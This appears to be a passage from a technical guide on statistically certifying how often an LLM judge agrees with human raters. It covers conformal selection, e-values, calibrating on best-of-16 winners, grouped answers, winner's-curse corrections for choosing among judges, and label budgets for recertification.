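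The choice of γ determines which list lengths get weaker guarantees. Zhu and Simeone used γ = 50 in their main tests on real data. In the example, this value lowers the level for the top four to 12.5%, the best possible. But the rejected calibration output with a score of 0.85 then weighs about 45 times as much as the 14th pool output, so the list of 14 gets no useful level. A large γ suits a user who expects to stop before the first rejected calibration output.

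Using e-values doesn't always reduce power. Fischer and Sechidis apply them to knockoffs, a method that finds relevant variables by comparing each one with a synthetic copy. At a fixed level of 20%, knockoffs select either no variables or at least five. The fixed-level method selected no variables in 1,490 of 2,000 simulated datasets with three relevant variables. In those 1,490, Fischer and Sechidis's version selected 3.27 variables on average, at an average level of 31%. In the other 510, it selected the same variables as the fixed-level method and lowered the average level to 17.8%.

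That version relies on a general principle from *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025), which is to assign an e-value to every subset of hypotheses and allow a list only if it passes a check against each subset. The resulting procedure never makes fewer discoveries than e-BH and often makes more. Zhu and Simeone leave improved versions of e-BH for conformal selection to future work. Xu and colleagues also studied the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, but the constructions they tried gave no useful freedom to choose another list unless the rule had already certified everything.

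#### Comparing the methods on data

Zhu and Simeone compared their method with three alternatives based on p-values. The naive one reports the smallest Benjamini–Hochberg level for the chosen list. The split version uses half the labels to choose a level and the other half to run conformal selection at that level. The third uses the simultaneous bound at δ = 0.10.

One dataset contained 215 job applicants, with 85 for calibration and 85 for testing, and the user traded list length against error. The other contained 58,000 sensor readings, with a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing, and the user wanted a list of at least 10% of the test items. The naive method failed the guarantee because its average ratio of true FDP to reported level exceeded 1. The other three methods met the guarantee, and the e-value method's ratio was closest to 1. The e-value method also met the 10% minimum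 in every run, while the split version often fell short.

Zhu and Simeone conclude that theirs is the only method that is both reliable and effective. But the comparison favours their method, because a bound that has to exceed the true FDP in 90% of runs will normally have an average ratio well below 1. In some of their runs, the true FDP was above the level their method reported. A fairer conclusion is that e-values give a better estimate of the error in a chosen list, while the simultaneous bound gives better protection against a bad list. Neither paper tested an AI judge or human ratings of model outputs.

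### What the user may choose, and what stays forbidden

| Choice made after seeing the scores and labels | Conformal selection | Simultaneous bound | E-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| List length K | no | yes | yes |
| Error level | no | yes, by choosing a list whose bound is acceptable | yes, by choosing a list whose α̂ is acceptable |
| Arbitrary subset | no | yes, but the bound may reach 100% | yes, at a recalculated level |
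| Failure probability δ | not used | no | not used |

Both methods let a company keep the top two answers from a list of 20, but neither is likely to give a useful figure for them. With 500 labels and 9,500 unlabelled answers, the largest possible e-value is 501, so the lowest level the e-value method could give for two answers is 9,500/(2 × 501), or about 950%. For the top 100 answers, the lowest level is 19%. A list needs at least 190 answers to reach 10%, which is also the minimum for conformal selection.

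Besides the judge and the acceptance standard, the company must also fix γ or the shape of the simultaneous bound before it looks at the calibration labels. It can't rerun the simulation until T comes out low, or compute both certificates and publish the more flattering one as if it had planned that method.

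## What changes when one winner is taken from many answers to the same prompt?

Suppose the company's model now writes 16 answers to each customer question, and the company sends the one the judge scores highest. To calibrate, the company generates 16 answers to each of 200 past questions, and the judge scores all 3,200. The budget covers 200 human labels, so the company could label either one random answer per question or the winner of each question. Only labels on the winners directly measure how often people accept the answers customers will receive.

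### Why answers to one prompt are not separate items

Single answers are not exchangeable across prompts because answers to the same prompt share its difficulty. If people reject one answer to a confusing question, they will probably reject many of the other 15. Swapping two answers between prompts could put a good answer among 15 bad ones, which rarely happens naturally.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses a weaker condition called hierarchical exchangeability. Swapping whole groups, or observations within a group, doesn't change the joint distribution. The paper's example is a study that samples classrooms and then children within each classroom. For the company, a group is a prompt with all its answers.

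Ignoring how answers are grouped by prompt can raise the error rate above its target. Suppose there are nine calibration prompts with 16 answers each, and all 16 answers to a prompt have the same misfit. Split conformal prediction at α = 0.05 would treat these as 144 separate values and use the 138th smallest as its threshold. That value belongs to the prompt with the largest misfit. A new prompt exceeds the largest of nine with probability 1/10, so the error rate is 10% instead of 5%.

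Lee and colleagues correct this by weighting the calibration answers. If there are K calibration prompts, each answer to a prompt with n answers gets weight 1/((K + 1)n), and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite misfit. In the case above, the nine prompts have a total weight of 0.9, which is less than the required 0.95, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns every label. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and it exceeds this by at most 2/(K + 1) if answers to different prompts never have the same misfit.

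With 200 prompts that each have the same number of answers, ignoring the grouping by prompt lowers average coverage by less than half a percentage point. It harms the exact binomial bound much more, because that bound assumes independent labels. If labels on two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.75, roughly what Landesberg's reference scores imply, 3,200 labels estimate an average about as precisely as 260 independent labels would (3,200/(1 + 15 × 0.75)).

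Even with the right weights, this guarantee applies to a random answer to a new prompt. The winner isn't random, because it is chosen from 16 answers using the judge's scores.

### Calibrating on winners

The company can avoid both problems by treating each prompt, with its 16 answers and their scores, as one item. If the 200 calibration prompts are a random sample of the prompts the company receives, these items are exchangeable with a new prompt and its 16 answers. If the same best-of-16 rule then picks one winner from every item, the winners are exchangeable too. The company can therefore use the human labels on the calibration winners to calibrate a statement about the next winner. This follows from the definition of exchangeability and isn't taken from a particular paper.

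Other work on language models also treats the prompt as the unit. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples several answers to a question and ranks them by how often they occur. It uses the rank of an acceptable answer as the question's nonconformity score.

1. Draw 200 prompts at random and generate 16 answers to each, with the same model and settings as in deployment.
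2. Let the judge score all 3,200 answers and keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Break ties with the same rule as in deployment.
3. Have people label the 200 winners.
4. Apply the exact binomial bound or the conformal rule to these 200 labels.

Suppose every winner scores above 0.5, so the judge accepts it, and people reject 12 of the 200. At δ = 0.10, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 8.8%, so the company can state that people would accept at least 91% of best-of-16 winners. For a certificate at α = 0.10, the exact bound would allow up to 14 rejected winners, and the conformal rule would allow up to 19 but gives only an average guarantee.

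The answers within a prompt don't have to be exchangeable for this to work. The model could write each answer as a revision of the previous one, or stop once an answer scores above 0.9, as long as it follows the same procedure on the calibration prompts. But changing the number of answers after calibration matters, because it changes which answers win.

#### What labels on random answers would measure

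Labelling one random answer per prompt also takes 200 labels, and those labels are independent if the prompts are. But they estimate how often the judge disagrees with people on a typical answer rather than on a winner. The table compares the two rates, using the normal model and the overrated answers from earlier. In the last three rows, people reject only the overrated answers, and an overrated answer always scores higher than one that isn't overrated.

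| Pattern of judge errors | Disagreement on a random answer | Disagreement on the winner of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 25% | 6% |
| 2% of answers overrated, independently | 2% | 28% |
| All 16 answers overrated on 2% of prompts | 2% | 2% |
| One answer overrated on 32% of prompts | 2% | 32% |

Labels on random answers can't distinguish the last three cases, because people would reject about 4 of the 200 in each. With exactly 4 rejections, the company would get an upper bound of just under 4%, which may be far too low for the winners. Without further assumptions, the disagreement rate on winners that the judge accepts can be up to 16 times the share of all answers that people reject.

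About 12 of the 200 random answers will happen to be winners, and the company can validly use those labels. But even if people accept all 12, the upper bound on the rate at which they reject winners is 17.5%, compared with 1.1% if they accept all of 200 winners.

### Keeping only the best winners

The company may want to keep only some of the winners, for example to train its next model. If it generates 16 answers to each of 10,000 new prompts and keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring winners, it selects first within prompts and then across them. Calibrating on winners accounts for the first selection. To account for the second, the company treats each winner as one item and applies the top-K rule, so its reference set contains the calibration winners that outscore the best winner it left out.

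About 20 of the 200 calibration winners will score that high. At α = 0.10, the conformal rule then allows one disagreement. The exact bound can't certify this list, because even 20 agreements out of 20 leave an upper bound of 10.9% on the disagreement rate. The other 3,000 judge scores determine which answers win, but they don't help here because they have no human labels.

Conformal selection works the same way on winners. With 200 labelled winners and 10,000 new ones, the shortest list it can certify at α = 0.10 has 498 winners.

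### An acceptable winner and the best of the 16

A label that records only whether people accept the winner can't show that it is the best of the 16 answers, because it gives no information about the 15 that lost.

The best of the 16 answers can also be unacceptable. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) points out that for some questions the model samples no admissible answer, which limits how far any method can reduce the risk. If this happens on 5% of the company's prompts, people will reject at least 5% of winners however good the judge is, unless the company sometimes sends no answer.

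To check that a winner is the best of 16 answers, human raters have to compare it with the other 15. For 200 prompts, this could take 3,000 comparisons instead of 200 labels, although raters can stop at the first answer they prefer to the winner. There may also be no single best answer, because the majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Picking the best of many answers is also harder for the judge than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, found that judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified reference from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. A judge that ranks the reference above each alternative 90% of the time would rank it above all seven only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. Errors involving the same reference are usually correlated, so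 the real drop should be smaller.

#### A guarantee for picking the best answer

Li and colleagues use a two-stage method to extend selective evaluation from two answers to many. Each calibration prompt is labeled only with the answer people like best, and the judge either picks one answer or abstains.

1. For each calibration prompt, find the rank that the judge gives to the human favourite. Take the rank at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the sorted list, where N is the number of calibration prompts, and call it k. For a new prompt, the judge's top k answers form a shortlist, which contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α.
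2. Measure the judge's lead, the gap between its favourite and the runner-up on the shortlist. Use fixed-sequence testing to find a threshold λ for the lead above which the judge picks wrongly at most a fraction ε of the time, among prompts whose shortlist contains the human favourite.

If the judge picks an answer only when its lead is at least λ, the stated guarantee is

P(judge picks the human favourite | lead ≥ λ) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α), with probability at least 1 − δ.

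With α = ε = 0.10, the guarantee is 81%. It requires an extra assumption, because the shortlist could miss the human favourite more often when the judge has a large lead. Li and colleagues assume that a larger lead never makes a miss more likely, and report that their data support this. Without the assumption, if the judge picks an answer on 64% of prompts, the shortlist could miss the human favourite on up to 10/64 of those prompts, and the guarantee would fall to about 76%. The shortlist's coverage is also guaranteed only on average.

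In tests with ten candidates per prompt, the largest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, picked the human favourite on 54% to 60% of prompts when it could not abstain. With the two-stage method and the best confidence measure, it picked an answer on 64% to 72% of prompts and reached the 81% target in 95% to 97% of random splits. With the same judge and measure, the single-stage method, which thresholds confidence over all ten candidates, reached the target in 72% to 79% of splits.

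Li and colleagues attribute the single-stage failures to disagreement no longer falling steadily as confidence rises. But losing that pattern should reduce the certified share, not the agreement rate. In one single-stage test with a target of 81%, the smallest judge averaged only 74% agreement. A valid bound should not produce an average this far below the target on random splits of the same data, so the comparison is weak evidence that the second stage is necessary.

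The labels are also less direct than the guarantee suggests. The datasets contained human comparisons of pairs of answers, and Li and colleagues took the answer that people preferred most often as the favourite. When a prompt had too few answers, they had other models write more, prompting them to imitate answers that people had not preferred so that the new ones would not be better than the favourite. The original raters never saw these added answers, so for these prompts the claim that the favourite is the best of 10 or 20 is partly an assumption.

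### Certifying several answers per prompt

Some users want every good answer rather than one per prompt. A company collecting training data might generate 16 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts and keep as many of the 16,000 as it can while limiting the FDR. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (Lee and Ren, 2026) extends conformal selection to grouped data like these.

Lee and Ren first draw one answer at random from each of the K calibration prompts. Under hierarchical exchangeability, these K answers are exchangeable with any one new answer, so each new answer gets a valid conformal p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule can still fail to control the FDR, and they give an example where it fails by a wide margin. The earlier proof moved one pool answer into a bag with the calibration answers and held the rest of the pool fixed. But here the rest of the pool includes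 15 other answers to the same prompt, and these could reveal which answer in the bag came from the pool.

#### Leaving out the answer's own prompt

Lee and Ren's solution is to give each new prompt j its own score cut-off T_j, calculated without any of that prompt's answers. If m is the total number of new answers, T_j is the lowest cut-off at which

(1 + rejected drawn answers above the cut-off) × m/(K + 1) ≤ α̃ × (answers to other new prompts above the cut-off),

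where the drawn answers are those from the calibration prompts. An answer to prompt j that scores below T_j gets an e-value of zero. One that scores above it gets

E = (K + 1)/(1 + rejected drawn answers above T_j).

The e-BH procedure then selects the list. Any α̃ fixed in advance keeps the FDR at or below α, but Lee and Ren recommend α̃ = 0.9α. With α̃ = α, the e-values can fall just below the level e-BH requires, in which case the method would certify nothing.

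The e-values are valid because their expectation, counting only cases where people would reject the new answer, is at most 1. Suppose that people would reject the new answer and that it scores above T_j. The 1 in the denominator then counts the new answer, so the denominator is c, the number of rejected answers above the cut-off in a bag of K + 1. By the same reasoning, the cut-off depends only on the contents of the bag and the other prompts. Each member of the bag is equally likely to be the new answer, so the new answer is one of these c with probability c/(K + 1). When it is, the e-value is (K + 1)/c, which makes the expectation 1. If no rejected answer in the bag is above the cut-off, the contribution is zero.

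With 200 calibration prompts, the largest possible e-value is 201. For 16,000 new answers and α = 0.10, a list therefore needs at least 797 answers, which could all come from 50 prompts. If three rejected drawn answers are above the cut-off, the list needs at least 3,185 answers.

This version needs only 200 human labels, because it doesn't use the labels of the answers it didn't draw. A second version uses the labels of all 3,200 calibration answers and weights each by 1/16. It doesn't depend on a random draw, so its results are more stable, but it had less power in Lee and Ren's simulations. Its power depends mostly on the number of prompts, so labelling more answers to the same prompts is an expensive way to get longer lists.

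#### Assumptions and results

Both versions assume that the number of answers to a prompt is independent of their quality. A company that stops generating once it finds a high-scoring answer breaks this assumption. Answers that build on earlier ones can break exchangeability within the prompt. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops prediction sets that don't require this exchangeability.

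In simulations with 200 calibration groups and between 20 and 200 new groups, Lee and Ren's methods kept the FDR at or below every target from 5% to 25%. With one draw per group, the e-values selected almost the same items as the p-values, which have no such guarantee. Lee and Ren then used California census data to find people who earned more than $50,000 a year. They formed 858 groups by occupation, class of worker and position in the household, and used 650 for calibration and 200 for testing. The average FDP over 500 random draws stayed within the target. They used the same calibration and test groups throughout, so this average doesn't show how much the results would vary with other groups.

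Another test used 389 patients from 29 health centres to find those who would benefit from a nurse-led programme, with simulated outcomes for the treatment each patient did not receive. None of the tests involved AI judges, and answers to one prompt may be much more alike than people in the same occupation.

If the company then keeps only the highest-scoring certified answer to each prompt, the FDR guarantee no longer applies. When the company needs one answer per prompt, calibrating on winners is simpler and uses the same 200 labels.

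## What if the judge or its threshold was itself chosen for high agreement?

The methods so far treat the judge as fixed. In practice, a company tries several models, prompts and scoring rules on its labelled answers and keeps the combination that agrees best with people. This creates a second winner's curse, because the chosen judge's measured agreement rate tends to be too high.

Suppose the company tries 20 judges, each of which truly agrees with people on 85% of answers, and measures each on a separate set of 200 human labels. The standard error of a measured rate is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87, so the top-scoring judge appears to agree with people on about 90% of answers.

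The exact binomial bound doesn't protect against this selection, because it is valid only for a judge fixed beforehand. At δ = 0.10, a single judge with a true disagreement rate of 15% gets an upper bound below 15% in slightly under 10% of calibration sets. The best of 20 such judges gets a bound below 15% about 87% of the time.

Labeling a separate set of 200 answers for each of 20 judges would take 4,000 labels. One accept-or-reject label can serve every judge, so most companies would use the same 200 answers for all of them. The judges then tend to fail on the same hard answers, and chance variation that moves all 20 agreement rates together doesn't affect which judge scores highest. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best judge then appears to agree on 88.3% of answers at ρ = 0.5 and on 87.1% at ρ = 0.8.

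*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures this for prompts tested on shared questions. Pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, and prompts written by a language model were the least diverse. It also reports that on one task, the best of 100 prompts, chosen on 100 questions, scored 8.8 points above its true accuracy. Choosing the best of four independent, equally accurate prompts would overstate accuracy by only about 5 points, so the effective counts probably understate the problem.

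The winner's curse is worse at the top of the ranking because there are fewer labels there. With 50 reference labels, a judge whose true disagreement rate is just above the 10% limit passes the exact test only 3.4% of the time. But among 20 such judges with independent errors, at least one passes about half the time.

Choosing a threshold raises the same problem. Fixed-sequence testing accounts for choosing among the thresholds of one judge. If the company runs it separately for 20 judges and keeps the judge with the largest certified share, it has 20 chances to certify a threshold wrongly. It could instead put all the judge-threshold pairs in one list, in an order fixed beforehand, and test them in that order until one fails.

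### Fresh labels for the winner

The simplest remedy is data splitting. The company chooses the judge and every setting using one set of labels, then certifies the choice using another. The second set did not influence the choice, so the exact bound is valid again. Unlike the other corrections, data splitting works even if nobody recorded how many judges the company tried.

If the company has to split 200 existing labels in half, the upper bound on the judge's disagreement rate will be looser. A judge that disagrees with people on 15% of the 100 answers left for testing gets a bound of about 21%, compared with 19% for the same rate on all 200. The company also has only half the labels for choosing the judge, so it may pick a worse one.

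Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, estimated the size of this second drawback for a trial of job training at 13 US sites. In simulations based on the trial, choosing the best site using half the data instead of all of it lowered the true effect at the chosen site by $514 on average, or more than a quarter. The loss depends on how much the candidates differ, and would be zero among 20 equally good judges.

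One split of the labels can handle both selections for top-ranked outputs. The company chooses a judge on 250 of its 500 labels and builds the reference set from the other 250. About 25 of those fall in the judge's top tenth, so at α = 0.10 the judge passes the exact bound only if people agree with it on all 25. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 2% passes 60% of the time, compared with 74% with 50 labels.

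### Simultaneous intervals

The company can use all its labels for both jobs if it computes bounds that hold for all 20 judges at once, because the bound is then valid for whichever judge it picks. A Bonferroni correction does this by giving each judge a failure probability of 0.10/20 = 0.005. If the chosen judge disagrees with people on 21 of 200 answers, the upper bound on its disagreement rate rises from 13.8% to about 17.3%, which is above the true rate of 15%.

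With few labels, the correction can make certification impossible. A judge with no disagreements on 50 reference labels still has an upper bound of 10.05% on its disagreement rate at the stricter level, just above α = 0.10.

Andrews and colleagues use a version that takes its multiplier from the largest error among all the candidates, which gives tighter intervals when their errors are correlated. But the multiplier is the same however far ahead the winner is. In the job-training trial, the San Jose site was so far ahead of the other 12 that selection had little effect on its estimate, but the simultaneous interval was still 47% longer than the conventional one.

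### Conditioning on the win

A conditional interval uses the winner's margin. Suppose the 20 measured rates are independent and approximately normal with a known standard error σ.

1. Hold the rates of the 19 losing judges fixed, and call the highest of them M.
2. The winner's measured rate x must be at least M. Given the win, x therefore follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with the part below M removed and the rest rescaled.
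3. If the winner's true agreement rate is μ, the probability that a winning rate is at most x is

   F(x; μ) = [Φ((x − μ)/σ) − Φ((M − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((M − μ)/σ)].

4. F falls as μ rises, so the company can solve for μ. The solution of F = 0.5 is an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The solution of F = 0.9 is a lower limit that holds in 90% of the cases where this judge wins.

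Andrews and colleagues prove that these statements hold for each possible winner separately. Their results also cover correlated estimates if the user knows the correlations or can estimate them well.

Here are the 90% lower limits for a winner with a measured agreement of 90%, when σ is 2.5 points and there are 20 judges. Without correction, the limit would be 86.8%.

| Runner-up's measured agreement | Conditional limit | Hybrid limit | Simultaneous limit |
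|---|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | 86.3% | 86.2% | 83.6% |
| 87.5% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| 89.5% | 61.2% | 81.9% | 83.6% |

The conditional limit is close to the uncorrected one when the winner is far ahead, but almost useless when the race is close. A judge with a true rate of 61% would hardly ever measure above 89.5%, but if it did, it would land only just above. A narrow win is therefore typical of a poor judge that got lucky. Because the method considers only the cases where this judge won, the rarity of such luck doesn't rule out that explanation. Andrews and colleagues note that the expected length of conditional intervals is infinite.

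#### The hybrid interval

The hybrid method rules out such extreme explanations by first computing a simultaneous interval, which uses a small part β of the allowed error probability. It then computes the conditional interval on the assumption that the true rate lies inside the simultaneous one. The table uses a one-sided version from *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), which suits a company that needs only a lower limit, with β = 0.01. With probability at least 99%, no judge's measured rate is then more than 3.29 standard errors above its true rate. This bound gives the truncated normal distribution an upper end as well as a lower one, so the lower limit can't fall below 90% − 3.29 × 2.5 ≈ 81.8%.

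Andrews and colleagues compared the methods on estimates of economic mobility for neighbourhoods in 50 US commuting zones, selecting the best neighbourhoods in each zone. Conventional 95% intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points wide, hybrid intervals 3.58 and conditional intervals 21.46. They recommend the hybrid method unless the user needs the conditional guarantee.

*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid method's guarantee is weaker because it averages over which candidate wins. If a poor judge wins only occasionally, its limit could be wrong most of the times it wins without breaking the guarantee. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) stresses that simultaneous intervals have the same weakness. A company that tests judges every month can probably accept an average over winners. A company that publishes a certificate for a named judge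 has more reason to want the conditional version, but it may have to accept a very wide interval.

Newer methods improve on parts of this. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticises the hybrid method because reserving β keeps it from matching the uncorrected interval even when the winner is obvious. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) corrects only for candidates that could plausibly have won and doesn't need normal errors, but in the simulations of *Infer-and-widen, or not?* its intervals were wider than the hybrid ones.

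The normal approximation is reasonable for 200 reference labels with 20 or 30 disagreements, but poor for 50 labels with one disagreement, which is the usual situation at the top of the ranking. Fresh labels are safer in that case.

### Selection rules made stable by noise

A company with several judges might also choose a judge separately for each answer. Each judge produces a conformal set at α = 0.10, and the company uses the smallest set. That set can miss the human label much more than 10% of the time. Suppose that for each answer, one of 20 judges, picked at random, returns an empty set and the other 19 return both labels. Each judge misses the human label on only 5% of answers, but the company always uses the empty set, which can't contain the human label.

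Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, limit the damage by making the choice partly random. A selection rule is stable if the data can only slightly change its probabilities of choosing each judge. Formally, there must be a fixed reference distribution such that, whatever the sets look like, every outcome has probability at most

e^η × (its probability under the reference distribution) + τ.

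If each judge's sets miss with probability at most α, the chosen judge's set misses with probability at most αe^η + τ. When η = τ = 0, the choice does not depend on the data, so the bound is α and no correction is needed.

One stable rule adds Laplace noise to each set's size and picks the set with the smallest total. With sizes scaled from 0 to 1, the noise has scale 1/η. At e^η = 2 the scale is 1.44, more than the range of sizes, so the choice is close to random. A second rule picks each set with a probability that falls exponentially with its size.

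Hegazy and colleagues propose a more efficient rule, MinSE, which minimises the expected size of the chosen set among all choices that meet the stability condition. With τ = 0 and a uniform reference distribution over 20 judges, MinSE gives each judge a probability of at most e^η/20.

| Inflation factor e^η | How MinSE chooses | Error level each judge needs for a final 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at random among all 20 | 10% |
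| 2 | at random among the 10 smallest sets | 5% |
| 5 | at random among the 4 smallest sets | 2% |
| 20 | always the smallest set | 0.5% |

The last row is the Bonferroni correction. In the rows in between, the company gives up some freedom of choice in exchange for a less severe correction. The bound can't be improved in general, because in the example with the empty sets, MinSE picks the empty set with probability exactly e^η/20.

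The company can avoid the inflation by splitting its labels. It uses one part to fix a rule for choosing a judge and applies that rule to every answer in the other part. For each answer, it records where the human label's misfit ranks among the chosen judge's own misfits, and it calibrates on these ranks. The calibration answers and the new ones then go through the same selection, as they do when a company calibrates on best-of-n winners.

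Hegazy and colleagues tested the methods on one synthetic and three real regression problems with a 90% coverage target. The rules based only on stability covered the outcome more than 90% of the time. The recalibrated version came close to 90% and gave the shortest intervals on average. The team trained each model on a different part of the data, so the best model varied from item to item. This setup favours choosing a model separately for each item.

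### Choosing the score inside conformal selection

With conformal selection, a company would naturally run the method with each of its 20 judges and keep the longest certified list. Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, call this the greedy approach and found that it drastically violated FDR control. Suppose people would reject every answer and the 20 judges' scores are independent noise. Each judge has up to a 10% chance of producing a list, so the chance that at least one does is up to 88%, and every answer on that list is bad.

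The proof for conformal selection requires the list length to depend only on the unordered collection of calibration answers and one pool answer. The greedy choice of judge violates this requirement because it uses the human labels of the calibration answers but not of the pool answer. Bai and Jin's method, OptCS, restores the symmetry by choosing a judge separately for each pool answer.

1. Put answer j in the bag with the calibration answers and treat it as rejected by people.
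2. For each judge, recompute the p-values of the other pool answers by counting the rejected answers in the whole bag. Set the p-value of j to zero and run the Benjamini–Hochberg rule.
3. Choose the judge that gives the longest list, and call its length L_j. Compute the ordinary conformal p-value of j with this judge. Answer j qualifies if the p-value is at most αL_j/m.
4. After doing this for every pool answer, draw one random number U between 0 and 1. Find the largest r for which at least r qualifying answers have U × L_j ≤ r, and certify those answers.

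The first step can safely assume that people would reject answer j, because certifying j is an error only if they would. In that case, both the choice of judge and L_j depend only on the contents of the bag, and the p-value of j is at most αL_j/m with probability at most αL_j/m. The trimming in the last step ensures that a qualifying bad answer adds at most 1/L_j to the FDR on average. Each pool answer therefore adds at most α/m, as in the earlier proof.

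The method can choose different judges for different answers, but it usually chooses the same one because a single answer rarely changes which list is longest. Bai and Jin prove that, with independent data and a unique best judge, the method's power approaches that of the greedy choice as both datasets grow.

On eight simulated problems with 11 or 24 candidate models, OptCS had more power than every competing method that controlled the FDR, including one that set aside half the calibration data to choose a model. It also did better than the valid alternatives on five drug-discovery datasets with up to 17 models each.

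A second version lets the company train a score on the same labels that calibrate it. It adds every pool answer to the training data, labelled as if people had rejected it, and scores each answer with a model that did not train on that answer. Bai and Jin applied this version to the chest X-ray reports that Gui and colleagues studied, with 400 labelled reports and 100 new ones. The earlier method used 250 labels for training and 150 for calibration. Using all 400 for both raised power considerably for each of three types of classifier. With 100 new reports and α = 0.10, it also reduces the length of the shortest list that could be certified from seven reports to three.

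When Bai and Jin also let the method choose among several types of classifier, power fell slightly below that of the best types used alone. The labels again came from automatic comparison with radiologists' reports.

OptCS removes the bias that comes from choosing a judge, but the company must name the candidate judges before it sees the results. If the first 20 give short lists, it can't then add a 21st.

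### Evidence from selected models and prompts

Several recent studies measure this kind of selection in AI evaluation. They cover choosing a model or prompt by its average score over many questions, so their corrections apply to the company's choice of judge. They don't show how often people agree with the judge on its top-ranked answers.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* examines how often the top model in a ranking is truly the best. With data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the reported winner was truly the best in 0% to 58% of cases when the test prompts were redrawn. A statistical procedure that returns every plausible winner with 95% confidence listed between 8 and 35 models. These figures show how unstable first place is, but they don't measure how much a user loses by trusting it.

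Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much the winner's score is overstated. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of tasks, rank the models again, and measure how far each new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale the average excess down to match the full number of tasks. Resampling whole tasks preserves the correlation between models, so a company could use the same method to compare 20 judges on 200 shared labels. This would give a corrected estimate of the top judge's agreement but no guaranteed limit on it.

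Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the top model ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, it lowered the score of the two top-scoring models, out of 173, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction. As a check, the study chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

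In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts tuned for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. They used two search methods and four search budgets, which gave 176 combinations. For each combination, they tested a shortlist of prompts from the search on separate questions. They compared the best prompt's score with a reference value, which they calculated by repeatedly splitting those questions in two and using one part to weight the prompts and the other to measure accuracy.

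On average, the best score exceeded the reference by 3.1 or 1.4 points in mathematics and by 1.9 or 1.0 points in law, depending on the search method. It correctly showed whether tuning had improved on the default prompt in 109 of the 176 combinations, while SIREN, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, did so in 167.

The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value is based on SIREN's own rule. That rule weights each prompt by the exponential of its accuracy, so a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and a good prompt can exceed it without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of rule. In a fairer comparison, they also chose the best prompt on one part of the questions, scored it on the rest, and averaged over ten splits.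 The best score on the full set was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that average.

Statistical corrections can't account for unreported candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one provider tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it published one, which took second place. If a vendor sells the company a judge with a stated 90% agreement rate and doesn't disclose how many versions it tried, the company can't compute any of the corrections above and needs fresh labels of its own.

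## How many extra human labels does recertification need?

The number of labels needed depends more on where they fall in the ranking than on the method. Labels on low-scoring outputs give little information about the top-ranked ones, so a company that labels at random pays for many labels it can't use. Suppose the company keeps the top 10 or the top 100 of m = 1,000 outputs, with α = δ = 0.10. Each method needs a minimum number of labels to issue a certificate, whatever the raters decide. With exactly that many, it issues one only if the raters accept every labelled output that scores high enough to count.

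### The minimum for a top-K list

JOMI can certify a list only if d + 1 ≤ α(r + 1), where d is the number of disagreements among the r reference items. Even with no disagreements, the reference set needs at least

r = 1/α − 1

items, which is 9 at α = 0.10 and 19 at α = 0.05. Each disagreement that the company wants to tolerate adds another 1/α items.

The exact binomial bound needs more labels because its guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for the calibration set actually used. Both minimums count only labels for outputs above the cut-off.

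| Disagreements tolerated | Conformal rule, α = 0.10 | Exact bound, α = 0.10 | Conformal rule, α = 0.05 | Exact bound, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 22 | 19 | 45 |
| 1 | 19 | 38 | 39 | 77 |
| 2 | 29 | 52 | 59 | 105 |

A company that collects only the minimum number of labels will often fail to certify a good judge. If the judge disagrees with people on 5% of the top outputs, it passes the conformal rule at α = 0.10 with nine labels 63% of the time, and it passes the exact bound with 22 labels 32% of the time. To give this judge a 90% chance of passing, the company needs 49 labels for the conformal rule and about 190 for the exact bound.

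The company also has to choose the number of labels in advance. Suppose it labels 22 outputs, finds one disagreement, and labels 16 more, hoping to pass at 38. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% then has two chances to pass, and passes about 14% of the time instead of at most 10%.

If the company labels past outputs at random, only about one in 100 will score as high as the top 10 of 1,000. It therefore needs about 900 labels to get nine reference items on average, and about 2,200 to get 22. With 900 labels, it has only about a 60% chance of getting at least nine. Raising that chance to 90% takes roughly 1,450 labels.

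### Labelling only above the cut-off

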